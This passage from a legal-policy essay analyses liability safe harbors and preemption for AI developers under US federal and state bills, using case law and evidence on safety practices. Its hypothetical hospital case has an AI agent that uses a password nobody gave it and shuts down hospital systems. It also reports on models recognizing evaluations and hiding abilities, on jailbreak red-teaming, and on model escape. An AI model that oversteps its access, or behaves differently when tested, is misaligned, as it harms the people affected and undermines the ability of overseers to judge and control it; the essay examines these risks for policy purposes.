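Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. The most ambitious Senate plan came from talks among Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the plan would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge that decision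 in federal court. The plan would also bar states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons.

The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by the end of that month, and that Cruz said any committee work on a bill would have to wait for the session after the election.

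Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the main terms. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

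The Senate plan would let the government decide first and leave the company to go to court afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to win in court before it could stop anything. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. These limits would guard against politically motivated punishment, but they would also slow the response to a dangerous model. Hashim adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

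Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027 (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Senate Democrats already had an alternative to the stalled talks, a framework for catastrophic AI risks that Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published in October (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). President Trump can still veto any bill the new Congress passes.

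### Protection by displacing state law

Congress can protect developers without creating a safe harbor by displacing state law, including tort law, which is called preemption. If it displaced negligence claims against AI developers and created no federal claim to replace them, injured people could not sue for negligence even if a developer had ignored every required practice. A safe harbor at least limits protection to developers that follow the named practices.

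According to Hashim, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 but leave child safety laws in place. The three displaced laws are regulatory, so losing them would not in itself end anyone's negligence claim. Stanciuc says Anthropic's draft would displace state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and does not list ordinary suits for damages.

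Hashim reports that the wording of Anthropic's draft would, however, stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Tort law can provide damages and also injunctions, which are orders to stop harmful conduct. People living near a dangerous activity can sometimes get an injunction before anyone is hurt. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" for a court to restrict the development of frontier models. Anthropic called its preemption language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

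Small differences in a statute's wording can determine whether it blocks damages claims. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a ban on state "requirements" for cigarette advertising blocked some injury claims, because a damages award can impose a requirement just as a regulation does. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a federal ban on state boat safety laws and regulations did not block ordinary injury claims.

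The June 2026 House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft probably would not have barred general negligence law, which applies to barge owners and drivers as much as to AI developers. It would have been more likely to bar a state statute that made only AI developers strictly liable.

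The Senate's duty of care is harder to assess, because nobody outside the talks knows whether injured people could sue for a breach of it or whether it would replace the state duty. A clause preserving state claims would help victims but might not guarantee that those claims survive. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver claimed that her car should have had an airbag. Federal rules at the time deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices, and the federal statute preserved common-law liability. The Supreme Court still blocked the claim, because a duty to install airbags would have conflicted with the choice the rules allowed. An AI developer could make a similar argument if a federal law let it choose its own safety measures and a jury later found its choice careless.

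## Which cases the protection decides and which reach a court

The safe harbor in the driving statute describes the same act that a court would otherwise judge. In a reckless driving case, the driver's speed determines whether the 25 mph clause applies. If a driver does something at 60 mph that the legislature never imagined, the clause does not apply, and a court decides whether the act was reckless. The clause can protect a careless driver, but only at low speeds, where the worst crashes are rare.

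A safe harbor depends on what a developer did before the harm. A developer might test a model for hacking ability in March, release it in April and face a lawsuit over a November accident unrelated to hacking. The statute needs both conditions, which list what the developer must do, and a scope, which lists the claims the developer can then defeat. The two are the same in the driving statute, but the drafters of an AI statute choose them separately and can combine narrow conditions with a very wide scope.

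The first version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) made a certificate a defense to any claim for "personal injury or property damage caused by an artificial intelligence model", whether or not anyone had foreseen that type of injury. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that "no certification process can anticipate all potential risks" of complex AI systems. A coalition of consumer and children's groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. If the drone's AI system had a certificate, its developer would owe the victims' families nothing unless the developer had intended to bring down the plane.

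This is a problem for Stumpff Morrison's suggestion that safe harbors settle the likely cases and leave the rest to judges. That holds only if cases the drafters did not foresee go to court. Under the driving statute they usually do, and drafters who foresee less write fewer clauses, so courts get more cases. With a list of practices, drafters who foresee less write a shorter list. This makes the protection easier to earn without changing its scope, so the statute decides more hard cases, always in the developer's favor.

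Suppose victims bring 100 suits against developers that followed every practice on a list, and 70 of the suits concern dangers the drafters foresaw. A safe harbor that covers only those dangers decides 70 suits and leaves 30 to the courts, while one that covers every injury decides all 100. If only 40 suits concerned dangers the drafters foresaw, the narrower safe harbor would leave 60 to the courts, and the broader one would still decide all 100.

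Defenders can justify protection in some of these extra cases. If nobody could have foreseen an accident, a court applying negligence law would usually excuse the developer anyway, so the safe harbor takes little from the victim and avoids a trial. This defense does not cover dangers that the drafters missed but the developer could have found.

### A hospital accident under four laws

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that manages computer systems. The named practices require the developer to test whether the model can hack into networks when a user asks it to and whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, publish the results, and guard the model against theft. The developer does all of this.

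A data center company then tells the agent to free up computing capacity before a busy weekend. The agent finds an administrator's password that nobody gave it, enters the scheduling systems of several hospitals that rent space there, and shuts down the systems and their backups. No one approves or notices these steps. For two days the hospitals don't know which patients are due for surgery or dialysis, and the delays seriously injure 20 people. None of the practices covered an agent that breaks into systems without being asked while doing a harmless job.

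The patients sue the developer for negligence, arguing that a careful developer would have tested what the agent does when it comes across a password. Whether a court considers this argument depends on the law.

If compliance is only evidence of care, the court considers the argument in full. The patients must prove that the developer's carelessness caused their injuries, and the developer can show the jury its test results. Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed SB 813, argued that courts could already give good private standards proper weight this way. The version of SB 813 that became law takes this approach. Under its text on GovBuddy, the fact that an audit took place is relevant whether or not the system passed. The patients' lawyer could point out that the auditors never looked at how the agent used passwords.

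Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the court would not consider the patients' argument. The defense applies because they are suing over personal injuries, and the developer has to prove only that the agent had a certificate when they were hurt. The patients can then win only by showing intentional misconduct, and nobody intended to shut down a hospital. The data center company has the same defense. Oddly, the hospitals' claims for lost income might survive, because lost income is neither a personal injury nor property damage. However, negligence law seldom compensates for it.

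Under the May 2025 version, the patients could again argue that the developer was careless. An expert's testimony that a careful developer would have tested for this behavior would probably be enough to overcome the presumption of reasonable care. The patients would then have to prove carelessness, as they would without the presumption.

Illinois's SB 3444 protects developers only from liability for critical harms. Serious injuries to 20 patients are too few to qualify, so the patients can sue under ordinary negligence law unless the property damage reaches $1 billion.

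Now suppose the same failure seriously injures 150 patients. Nothing changes under the other three laws, because none of them has a threshold. Under SB 3444, 150 injuries meet the threshold, but the harm must also come about in one of the two ways the bill lists. This harm probably does, because the agent acted without meaningful human intervention, and a person who used someone else's password to shut down hospital computers would probably have committed a crime that requires intent. The developer published its protocol and test report and followed the protocol until release, so it is liable only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and no court considers whether it took reasonable care.

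The bill's text, published by the Illinois General Assembly, does not specify who has to prove what. A court would probably make the developer prove that it published the documents and followed the protocol, since these are conditions of the protection. The absence of intent or recklessness is also worded as a condition, so the patients could argue that the developer has to prove it. The developer would reply that people who allege recklessness normally have to prove it. If the patients had to prove intent, they would struggle; law professor Anat Lior told Fortune (2026) that doing so in a case involving AI "is going to be very hard".

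| Law | Does a court examine reasonable care with 20 seriously injured? | And with 150? | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance as evidence | Yes | Yes | The patients prove carelessness and the rest of their claim |
| SB 813, March 2025 (affirmative defense) | No | No | The developer proves that the agent had a certificate; the patients can then win only by showing intentional misconduct |
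| SB 813, May 2025 (rebuttable presumption) | Yes, once the patients introduce contrary evidence | Yes, on the same terms | The developer proves that the agent had a certificate; the patients introduce contrary evidence and prove their claim |
| SB 3444 | Yes | No, only intent or recklessness | With 20, the patients prove carelessness; with 150, the developer probably proves publication and adherence, and the burden on recklessness is unclear |

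SB 3444's definitions would also protect a developer better when its agent behaves worse. To win protection, the developer would have to argue that its own agent acted alone and did something criminal, while the patients would argue that a human was in charge. If the data center company had given the agent the password and authority over the servers, shutting them down might not have been a crime, and all 150 patients could have sued for negligence.

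The two sides could also dispute the number of victims. Illinois's SB 315 counts deaths and injuries from a single incident, but SB 3444 doesn't require a single incident, so a developer might add up injuries from several failures of the same model to reach 100. If 95 patients had sued and doctors were still finding others, neither side would know which law applied.

### The largest harms under SB 3444

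SB 3444 does the opposite of what the theory recommends. It leaves frequent accidents, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, to juries, and shields developers only from liability for the largest disasters, which lawmakers have little or no experience with.

The bill's protection is also broader than its conditions. The protocol must cover tests and safeguards for "reasonably foreseeable" critical harms, but the protection extends to all critical harms, including unforeseeable ones. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements under the European Union's AI Act, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models for dangers such as cyber and biological risks. An agreement to test for biological weapons could therefore help protect the developer from claims over the hospital accident.

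The protocol must also describe how the developer will monitor any model it deploys itself. Monitoring is probably the practice most likely to catch a danger nobody foresaw, but it starts after release, and the developer has to follow the protocol only until then.

A supporter of safe harbors could argue that developers most need certainty about disasters that could ruin them. That is a reason to limit the damages developers pay, but it doesn't show that a legislature can judge in advance whether a developer took enough care to prevent a disaster nobody had thought of.

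### Limits that send unforeseen harms to court

A legislature can make the theory work by narrowing the safe harbor, most simply by protecting developers only against claims over listed risks. Ohio's HB 628 does this, and the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) would limit its presumption against liability in the same way. If an IVO's license covers only certain markets, the AI system must also belong to one of them for the developer to be protected. Under either bill, the hospital patients could sue as if there were no safe harbor unless an IVO had checked the agent for the risk that injured them.

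Andrew Freedman, co-founder of SB 813's sponsor, Fathom, discussed a revised plan in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Under the plan, companies would seek certification in a particular risk area, such as children's safety, in exchange for protection from certain levels of liability.

How well this limit works depends on how broadly the list describes each risk. SB 813's first version required certifiers to have a plan for the risk of "model autonomy". The hospital accident fits that label, even though none of the practices addressed it. If a license covered "cybersecurity", the parties would argue over whether the agent's break-in counted. Ohio's HB 628 requires the attorney general to "expressly and specifically" identify the risks each IVO may check, which should reduce such arguments but won't end them. Minnesota's bill doesn't specify what evidence overcomes the presumption, so a court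 would have to decide that too.

A tighter limit would protect a developer only if it had followed a practice meant to reduce the danger that caused the harm. Tort law already limits the effect of violating a safety statute to the type of accident the statute was meant to prevent, and it could limit the effect of following a safety practice in the same way. In the hospital case, the developer tested whether the model could hack into networks at a user's request, so those tests would not protect the developer when the agent broke in without being asked.

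Developers would then prefer vague practices, since "general safety testing" arguably addresses every danger. Ohio's bill partly remedies this by requiring an IVO's plan to include measurable targets for each risk. If none of the targets concerned unrequested break-ins, a court could conclude that none of the practices addressed such break-ins.

A legislature could instead protect developers only against claims over dangers they did not know about. A court would then hear the patients' case if the developer's engineers had seen the agent use a stray password during testing, but the safe harbor would apply if nobody at the company knew. This would give developers a reason not to look for dangers, as SB 813's first version did for users of certified models. The legislature can remove that reason by also excluding dangers the developer should have known about. But deciding what a developer should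 have known is a large part of a negligence trial, so the safe harbor would then prevent much less litigation.

Evidence from outside the company could make this question easier to answer. Ohio's IVOs would have to report every year on risks beyond those they were licensed to check, without identifying the companies. The state would publish redacted versions of these reports. Once an IVO had warned in one of them that agents were using passwords they happened to find, a developer could not easily claim that nobody knew about the danger.

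### Exceptions and what they cost

Some bills keep a wide scope but make exceptions for bad conduct. The first version of SB 813 made an exception only for intentional misconduct, and the coalition that opposed it warned that a certified developer could "recklessly cut corners" and keep its protection. SB 3444 makes exceptions for both intentional misconduct and recklessness.

Recklessness usually means going ahead despite knowing about a serious danger, or about facts that make the danger obvious. Suppose the engineers had twice seen the agent use a password it found in a test environment, and the company released it anyway because a fix would have taken a month. A jury might call that reckless, or it might accept that the engineers expected the agent to behave differently outside a test. The 150 patients could argue recklessness under SB 3444, but not under SB 813's affirmative defense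 unless a court stretched the meaning of "intentional misconduct" to cover the company's conduct.

Because the exception depends on what the engineers knew, some cases go to court even though the developer will eventually win them. The evidence is in the company's records, so a court often can't tell whether the exception applies until the patients' lawyers have read those records and questioned the engineers. By then the developer has paid for much of the litigation it hoped to avoid.

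Suppose defending a suit costs $3 million if it reaches that stage and $200,000 if a judge dismisses it early. The table shows the cost of defending ten suits against compliant developers, using invented figures for how many survive.

| Protection | Suits that survive early dismissal | Cost of defending all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $30 million |
| Complete defense | 0 | $2 million |
| Defense with an exception for recklessness | 4 | $13.2 million |
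| Defense with an exception for dangers the developer should have known about | 9 | $27.2 million |

A complete defense saves $28 million. The recklessness exception reduces that saving by 40%, and the broader exception reduces it by 90%. The real proportions would depend on the statute's wording and how readily judges dismiss weak claims.

A bad faith exception would remove protection from a developer that ran the hacking tests on a deliberately weakened version of its agent. Few people would want to protect that developer. But bad faith depends on motive, and a plaintiff's lawyer can allege a bad motive in almost any case, so the exception might leave honest developers much less certain that they are protected.

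Legislators can make exceptions cheaper to litigate by tying them to facts that a judge can check early. For example, a developer could lose its protection if an internal report recorded the same dangerous behavior and the company did nothing about it within 30 days. The hospital patients would then need one document instead of a long investigation into what the engineers were thinking. The named practices would have to require such reports so that developers don't write fewer of them.

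### How courts change safe harbors

Even a safe harbor with no written exceptions may acquire some. Davies examined safe harbors in federal labor and copyright law and concluded that they are "rhetorically irrebuttable" but "practically rebuttable", meaning that they look absolute but courts and agencies keep adding exceptions and new interpretations. As early as 1959, a court warned in a labor standards decision that an employer's good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice was "not to be considered a safe harbor in every storm".

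One of Davies's examples is the garment industry. In 1959 Congress banned unions from pressuring an employer's customers and suppliers to stop dealing with that employer. It also banned agreements in which an employer promises a union not to do business with another company. Congress exempted the garment industry from both bans so that unions could fight sweatshops in a business that divides its work among many contractors.

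Courts at first enforced the exemption firmly and refused to extend it to other industries. In 1994 a federal appeals court decided to interpret it according to its purpose and to consider outside evidence when an agreement was ambiguous. In 2003 another appeals court held that the exemption did not excuse a union from its duty to represent its members fairly and in good faith. The unions won both cases, but the exemption no longer guaranteed that outcome.

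A court could treat an AI developer's certificate the same way. It might hold that a developer that hid the password problem from its certifier never had a valid certificate, or that the legislature did not mean to protect bad faith. But the hospital patients could not count on this, because courts made the two garment decisions only when the exemption was 35 and 44 years old.

Judges also disagree about adding exceptions to safe harbors. In 1997, one federal appeals court held that a law protecting banks that report possible crimes applies only when the bank has a good-faith suspicion. In 1999, another refused to add that requirement because Congress had not written it.

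Courts can also narrow an exception until victims can hardly use it. Copyright law protects website operators that store users' files, but not if they are aware of facts that make an infringement apparent. A federal appeals court ruled that this exception applies only if the operator actually knew facts that would make the specific infringement obvious to an ordinary person with no expertise in music or copyright law. Davies thinks the exception is now so narrow that it "practically vanishes from the statute".

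If a court read an AI statute this way, a test log that would alarm any engineer might not count, because an ordinary person would not understand it. A legislature that wants an exception for known dangers should therefore specify that the danger need only be obvious to a competent engineer.

As a condition of protection, the same copyright law requires websites to accommodate standard technical measures for protecting copyrighted works, but only measures developed through a "broad consensus" of copyright owners and service providers. This condition has turned out to require almost nothing. Davies points out that nobody has a duty to help reach a consensus, so a website that dislikes such measures can stay out of the discussions. A safe harbor for AI developers that follow "industry consensus" would have the same gap for every danger on which the industry had not agreed.

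Another of Davies's examples suggests a better way to deal with the unforeseen. In 2001 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections, ruled that an employer may stop recognizing a union on its own only if the union has actually lost its majority. But an employer that keeps recognizing a union without majority support may also be breaking the law. An employer unsure whether the union still had a majority therefore risked breaking the law either way. The Board let such employers request a secret ballot and promised not to penalize them for continuing to recognize the union in the meantime.

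This safe harbor protects employers that refer a hard case to someone with the authority to decide it, so the employer doesn't have to guess correctly. An AI statute could do the same for dangers missing from its list. A developer that discovered the password problem could report it to a regulator and follow the regulator's instructions about whether to suspend the agent. Nobody could then sue the developer for following those instructions. Like the 25 mph clause, this would protect the act in dispute, which would be the developer's response to the danger. The regulator would need enough expert staff to answer within days.

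Davies's examples suggest that leaving exceptions out of a safe harbor may not give developers the certainty they expect. When the statute includes an exception, both sides at least know in advance what they will be arguing about. The examples come from two federal statutes, so they don't show how often courts reshape safe harbors or how state judges would treat one for AI.

### What partial certainty is worth

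Davies also thinks that safe harbors change more slowly than the common law. This helps their defenders, who can reply that developers benefit even from incomplete protection because it can reduce litigation risk without removing it. In the findings of SB 813's first version, the California Legislature argues that "reducing litigation risk encourages investment and fosters innovation".

The reply is right about many ordinary claims. With the invented figures above, a safe harbor with a recklessness exception still keeps 60% of the saving. In the earlier strict-courts example, partial protection was also enough to stop the developer from buying a wasteful extra measure. A safe harbor for listed risks can also give developers certainty about those risks. The developer would know before release that its hacking tests were sufficient for claims about hacking at a user's request, and a court would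 still hear the hospital case.

The argument is less convincing for the rare lawsuit that could cost billions, which is probably what investors and insurers fear most. Many such suits would involve dangers missing from any list, and the theory leaves those cases to judges. A developer that mainly wants protection from an unforeseen disaster would therefore gain little from a safe harbor that follows the theory.

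SB 3444 offers that protection, but not reliably, because it depends on the number of victims and on whether a jury finds recklessness. The act would also stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, perhaps years after a developer had relied on it to release a model. A cap on damages would address the fear of ruin more directly, and a court would still decide whether the developer should have tested what its agent did with a stray password.

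## Whether anyone knows enough to write the list of practices

Limiting a safe harbor to listed risks determines which claims it covers, but the practices it names must also reduce those risks. In the earlier example with strict courts, full protection made sense only if the legislature was more than five-sixths sure of its list of practices. That confidence is hard to reach for AI, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, finds only limited evidence of how well AI risk management works in the real world.

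Bills and proposals keep returning to six practices: capability evaluations, red-teaming, security for model weights, published safety frameworks, incident reporting and outside audits.

### Capability evaluations and red-teaming

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a network. A statute could require developers to run certain evaluations before release and to use methods that draw out the model's full ability. It could also require trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who don't.

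Findings about a model's abilities already affect who can use it. Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). After Anthropic released a safeguarded successor in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time for capability assessments. Keeping a model that is good at hacking from criminals for a few weeks probably prevents some harm, though nobody has measured how much. But this benefit comes from restricting access, which developers would not have to do under a safe harbor that required only tests.

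A developer could also test halfheartedly, or test well and ignore the results. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure tying release decisions to whether a danger threshold had been crossed.

Models also increasingly recognize evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its developer can honestly meet the condition and still learn little about how the model will treat customers. Tests of ability can also mislead, but only by understating what a model can do, since a model may hide an ability but can't demonstrate one it lacks. A statute can therefore treat a dangerous result as good evidence of danger, but it should be more cautious about treating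 a reassuring result as proof of safety.

Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find ways around its safeguards, has the best quantitative evidence of the six practices. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting past a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* explains that developers use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards, so red-teaming probably contributed to the increase, though developers also changed many other things between generations. Every system the institute tested remained vulnerable, which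 is worrying because several hours is not long for an organized criminal group.

If a statute required only "adversarial testing", a developer could comply by giving friendly testers one afternoon with the model. A better clause would require the developer to have outside experts attack the model for a set time, say 200 hours, then to fix the problems they find and let them try again.

### Security for model weights

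A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A statute could require developers to limit who can access the weights, record each access, and hire outside specialists to try to steal them.

There is little public evidence about how well information security works at AI developers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count it among the measures a developer needs to prevent theft and to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, but they assess what developers promise in writing. Companies have good reasons to keep their security details secret, and they may never learn about a theft that succeeded.

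A developer could meet a loosely worded security condition by securing its own offices, even if its engineers copied the weights to a contractor's poorly protected servers. Good security also doesn't prevent injuries from a customer's ordinary use of the model, so a safe harbor should count it as a defense only against claims that arise from the model's theft or escape.

### Safety frameworks on paper and in practice

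California, New York and Illinois already require large developers to publish safety frameworks. A safe harbor could protect developers that follow their own frameworks, as Illinois's SB 3444 would have done until release.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the highest score on each criterion would score 54%, so developers could promise far more than they do by adopting each other's commitments.

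Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody has identified yet. The hospital accident in the previous section involved such a danger. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Many also wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, which does not commit them to taking those steps.

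These are tough criteria for a young field, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for now. Their scores also cover only what companies wrote, whereas the Future of Life Institute's index covers conduct too. Its seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 2026, including public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The table gives the reviewers' grades for the companies' written frameworks and for the risk assessments they carried out on their main models.

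| Company | Safety framework | Risk assessment in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The institute let each reviewer weigh the evidence differently, so small differences between grades mean little. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold.

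Changes like these are a problem for a safe harbor that protects developers for keeping their own promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions and found that three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts of the revisions failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and for 30% they didn't even vaguely mention the general subject. Developers were more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%). An AI model did the first round of coding, and nobody besides Zhu coded the texts independently, so the exact percentages call for some caution.

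California requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, but the justification does not have to list each altered commitment. Zhu would require that list. A safe harbor could go further and hold each developer to the strictest framework it had published since it began training the model. That would stop a developer from loosening its commitments just before a risky release, but it might also lead developers to promise less from the start.

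None of these three studies directly measures how often developers keep their commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that many commitments are so vague that an outsider can't tell whether developers have kept them.

### Incident reports and outside audits

A safe harbor could require developers to report serious incidents within a fixed time, such as the 72 hours in Illinois's SB 315. The AI Security Institute, a government tester, provided a good recent example of a useful report in August 2026. It disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes so other testers can learn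 from them. The episode also suggests that a list requiring dangerous tests should require a secure place to run them.

One report by a public body doesn't show that companies would be as open when a report might help someone sue them. Even so, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

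The easiest way to get around a reporting rule is to monitor very little. Reporting also mainly helps future victims. A legislature can reasonably make it one condition of protection, but it is poor evidence that the developer was careful before the first accident.

Outside audits have a longer history in other industries. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points to aviation, where makers of aircraft software must document their work so that authorities can audit it, and argues that this helped innovation by making liability less uncertain. But aviation had decades to learn which records matter, and AI auditors have had very little practice. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero even for internal audits.

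Kierans and colleagues also give the 2011 Fukushima disaster as an example of how formal checks can fail. According to research they cite, Japan's nuclear industry had gone through its compliance procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge" about safety. An AI auditor could miss the same kind of problem if its only job was to confirm that a developer had followed its own framework, however weak. A safe harbor that relied on audits would have to let the auditor find the framework itself inadequate, and would have to withhold protection when the auditor did so.

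### Standards before accidents

Critics can conclude from all this that any list is premature. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) give a historical reason to agree in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Columbia Science and Technology Law Review). They use "standards" to mean agreed practices, such as engineering codes, rather than legal tests such as reasonable care. In their account, standards usually come late. Accidents reveal a weakness, lawsuits publicize it, the industry writes down a better practice, and courts gradually come to rely on that practice.

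Courts first judged railroad accidents without any formal codes. Industry associations then developed standards for brakes and for the couplers that join cars, and Congress later put such requirements into federal law. Agreement on automobile features such as seat belts took decades.

Governments and standards bodies are writing AI standards before anyone has much experience of AI accidents. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported court decisions about technology and found that compliance with a standard was almost never conclusive. They predict that courts will use AI standards as evidence, for example to support an expert's testimony, but are unlikely to treat them as safe harbors. A 2025 case over a Tesla crash fits the prediction. The judge let Tesla cite an industry scale of driving automation to argue that drivers had to supervise its system at all times, but the jury still ordered the company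 to pay more than $240 million.

This is mostly a forecast of what courts will do on their own. Hurwitz and Lu accept that a statute can require courts to do something else, and some states already have statutes that presume a product is not defective if it complied with certain standards. So the article doesn't settle what a legislature should do about AI. Its reasoning is still relevant, because a practice that nobody has checked against real accidents is an educated guess, and early standards can't easily replace what an industry learns over time. The historical pattern is also uncertain, and Hurwitz and Lu call it an intuition that could be the basis of future research.

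### The case for a provisional list

Waiting for experience may not help with the largest harms. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and some safety practice would halve that chance. The chance of ten years with no disaster is 0.99^50, or about 61%, without the practice and 0.995^50, or about 78%, with it. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the practice worked. A court that waited for accidents to show which practices were reasonable would wait a very long time, and people would die in those accidents.

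The effect of a safeguard is easier to measure when the injury is common. If a new safeguard halved the number of chatbot conversations that encourage self-harm, a developer with millions of users could see the drop within weeks. Lawmakers can therefore expect to learn quickly whether a list of practices for chatbots works. To judge a list meant to prevent catastrophes, they will have to rely on indirect signs, such as near misses and how long experts take to get past a model's safeguards.

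The *International AI Safety Report* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers may write useless rules if they act early and allow serious harm if they wait. A provisional list would be a compromise. It could expire after two years unless the legislature renewed it, and until then it would create only a weak rebuttable presumption, so a victim could still win by showing that a listed practice didn't work. The list would favor practices that produce information, such as red-teaming with published results, and each practice could then earn stronger protection as evidence for it came in. Legislators could start with commitments that at least one developer has already made, so they would not have to guess what is feasible.

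Some people injured during the trial period would lose good claims because of the presumption. A legislature could also renew the list out of habit. Opponents can fairly ask why compliance shouldn't simply remain evidence, which lets courts learn without burdening victims. The provisional list has little to offer unless a weak presumption would persuade developers to do more than they do now.

### Who revises the list

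A list written into a statute changes only when the legislature votes to amend it, which can take years. Companies can lobby over the first version, and those that already comply with it then have a reason to oppose a tougher one. The public can at least see how legislators voted.

An agency can move faster, although a formal rule with public comment often takes a year or more. It can also collect incident reports and hire people who understand them. Its main weakness is that it needs information from the companies it regulates and may have to recruit from them too.

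The easiest option for a legislature is to point to an outside framework, as Texas did with NIST's, but the publisher then decides when to update it. NIST issued the first version in 2023 and did not design it to decide lawsuits. The framework sets no measurable level of safety for a model, so Hurwitz and Lu expect the parties in a lawsuit to argue over whether the company complied with documents like this. Kierans and colleagues want six improvements in the next version, including a record of how a company weighed safety against its other aims.

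A framework that covers so many industries is harder for a few AI developers to capture, but politics can affect it more directly. NIST is a federal agency, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked a Biden order that had treated standards and testing as central to AI policy. A state that tied its safe harbor to the latest version of NIST's framework would be letting a federal agency change its liability law. Courts in some states would not allow that, because they bar legislatures from adopting future versions of an outside document in advance.

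Competing private bodies, such as Ohio's IVOs, can update their tests the fastest because they don't have to wait for approval. They are also the easiest for developers to capture, since developers pay them and can switch to a competitor. Ohio can revoke an IVO's license, which partly addresses this problem, but only after an accident.

The European Union combines private drafting with official approval. Under its AI Act, a company whose system conforms to a "harmonized standard" is presumed to meet the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover" them. European standards organizations write the standards, and the presumption applies once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to them. Much as in Ohio, a company gets no credit for matters the standard leaves out. But the presumption concerns the company's duties to regulators, and Hurwitz and Lu note that its effect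 on an injured person's claim would depend on each country's law.

Writing the standards has been slow. The first, EN 18286:2026 on quality management for high-risk systems, reached the Official Journal in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The main obligations for high-risk systems, which include those that evaluate job candidates, were originally due to start two months before the standard appeared. By then the EU had postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

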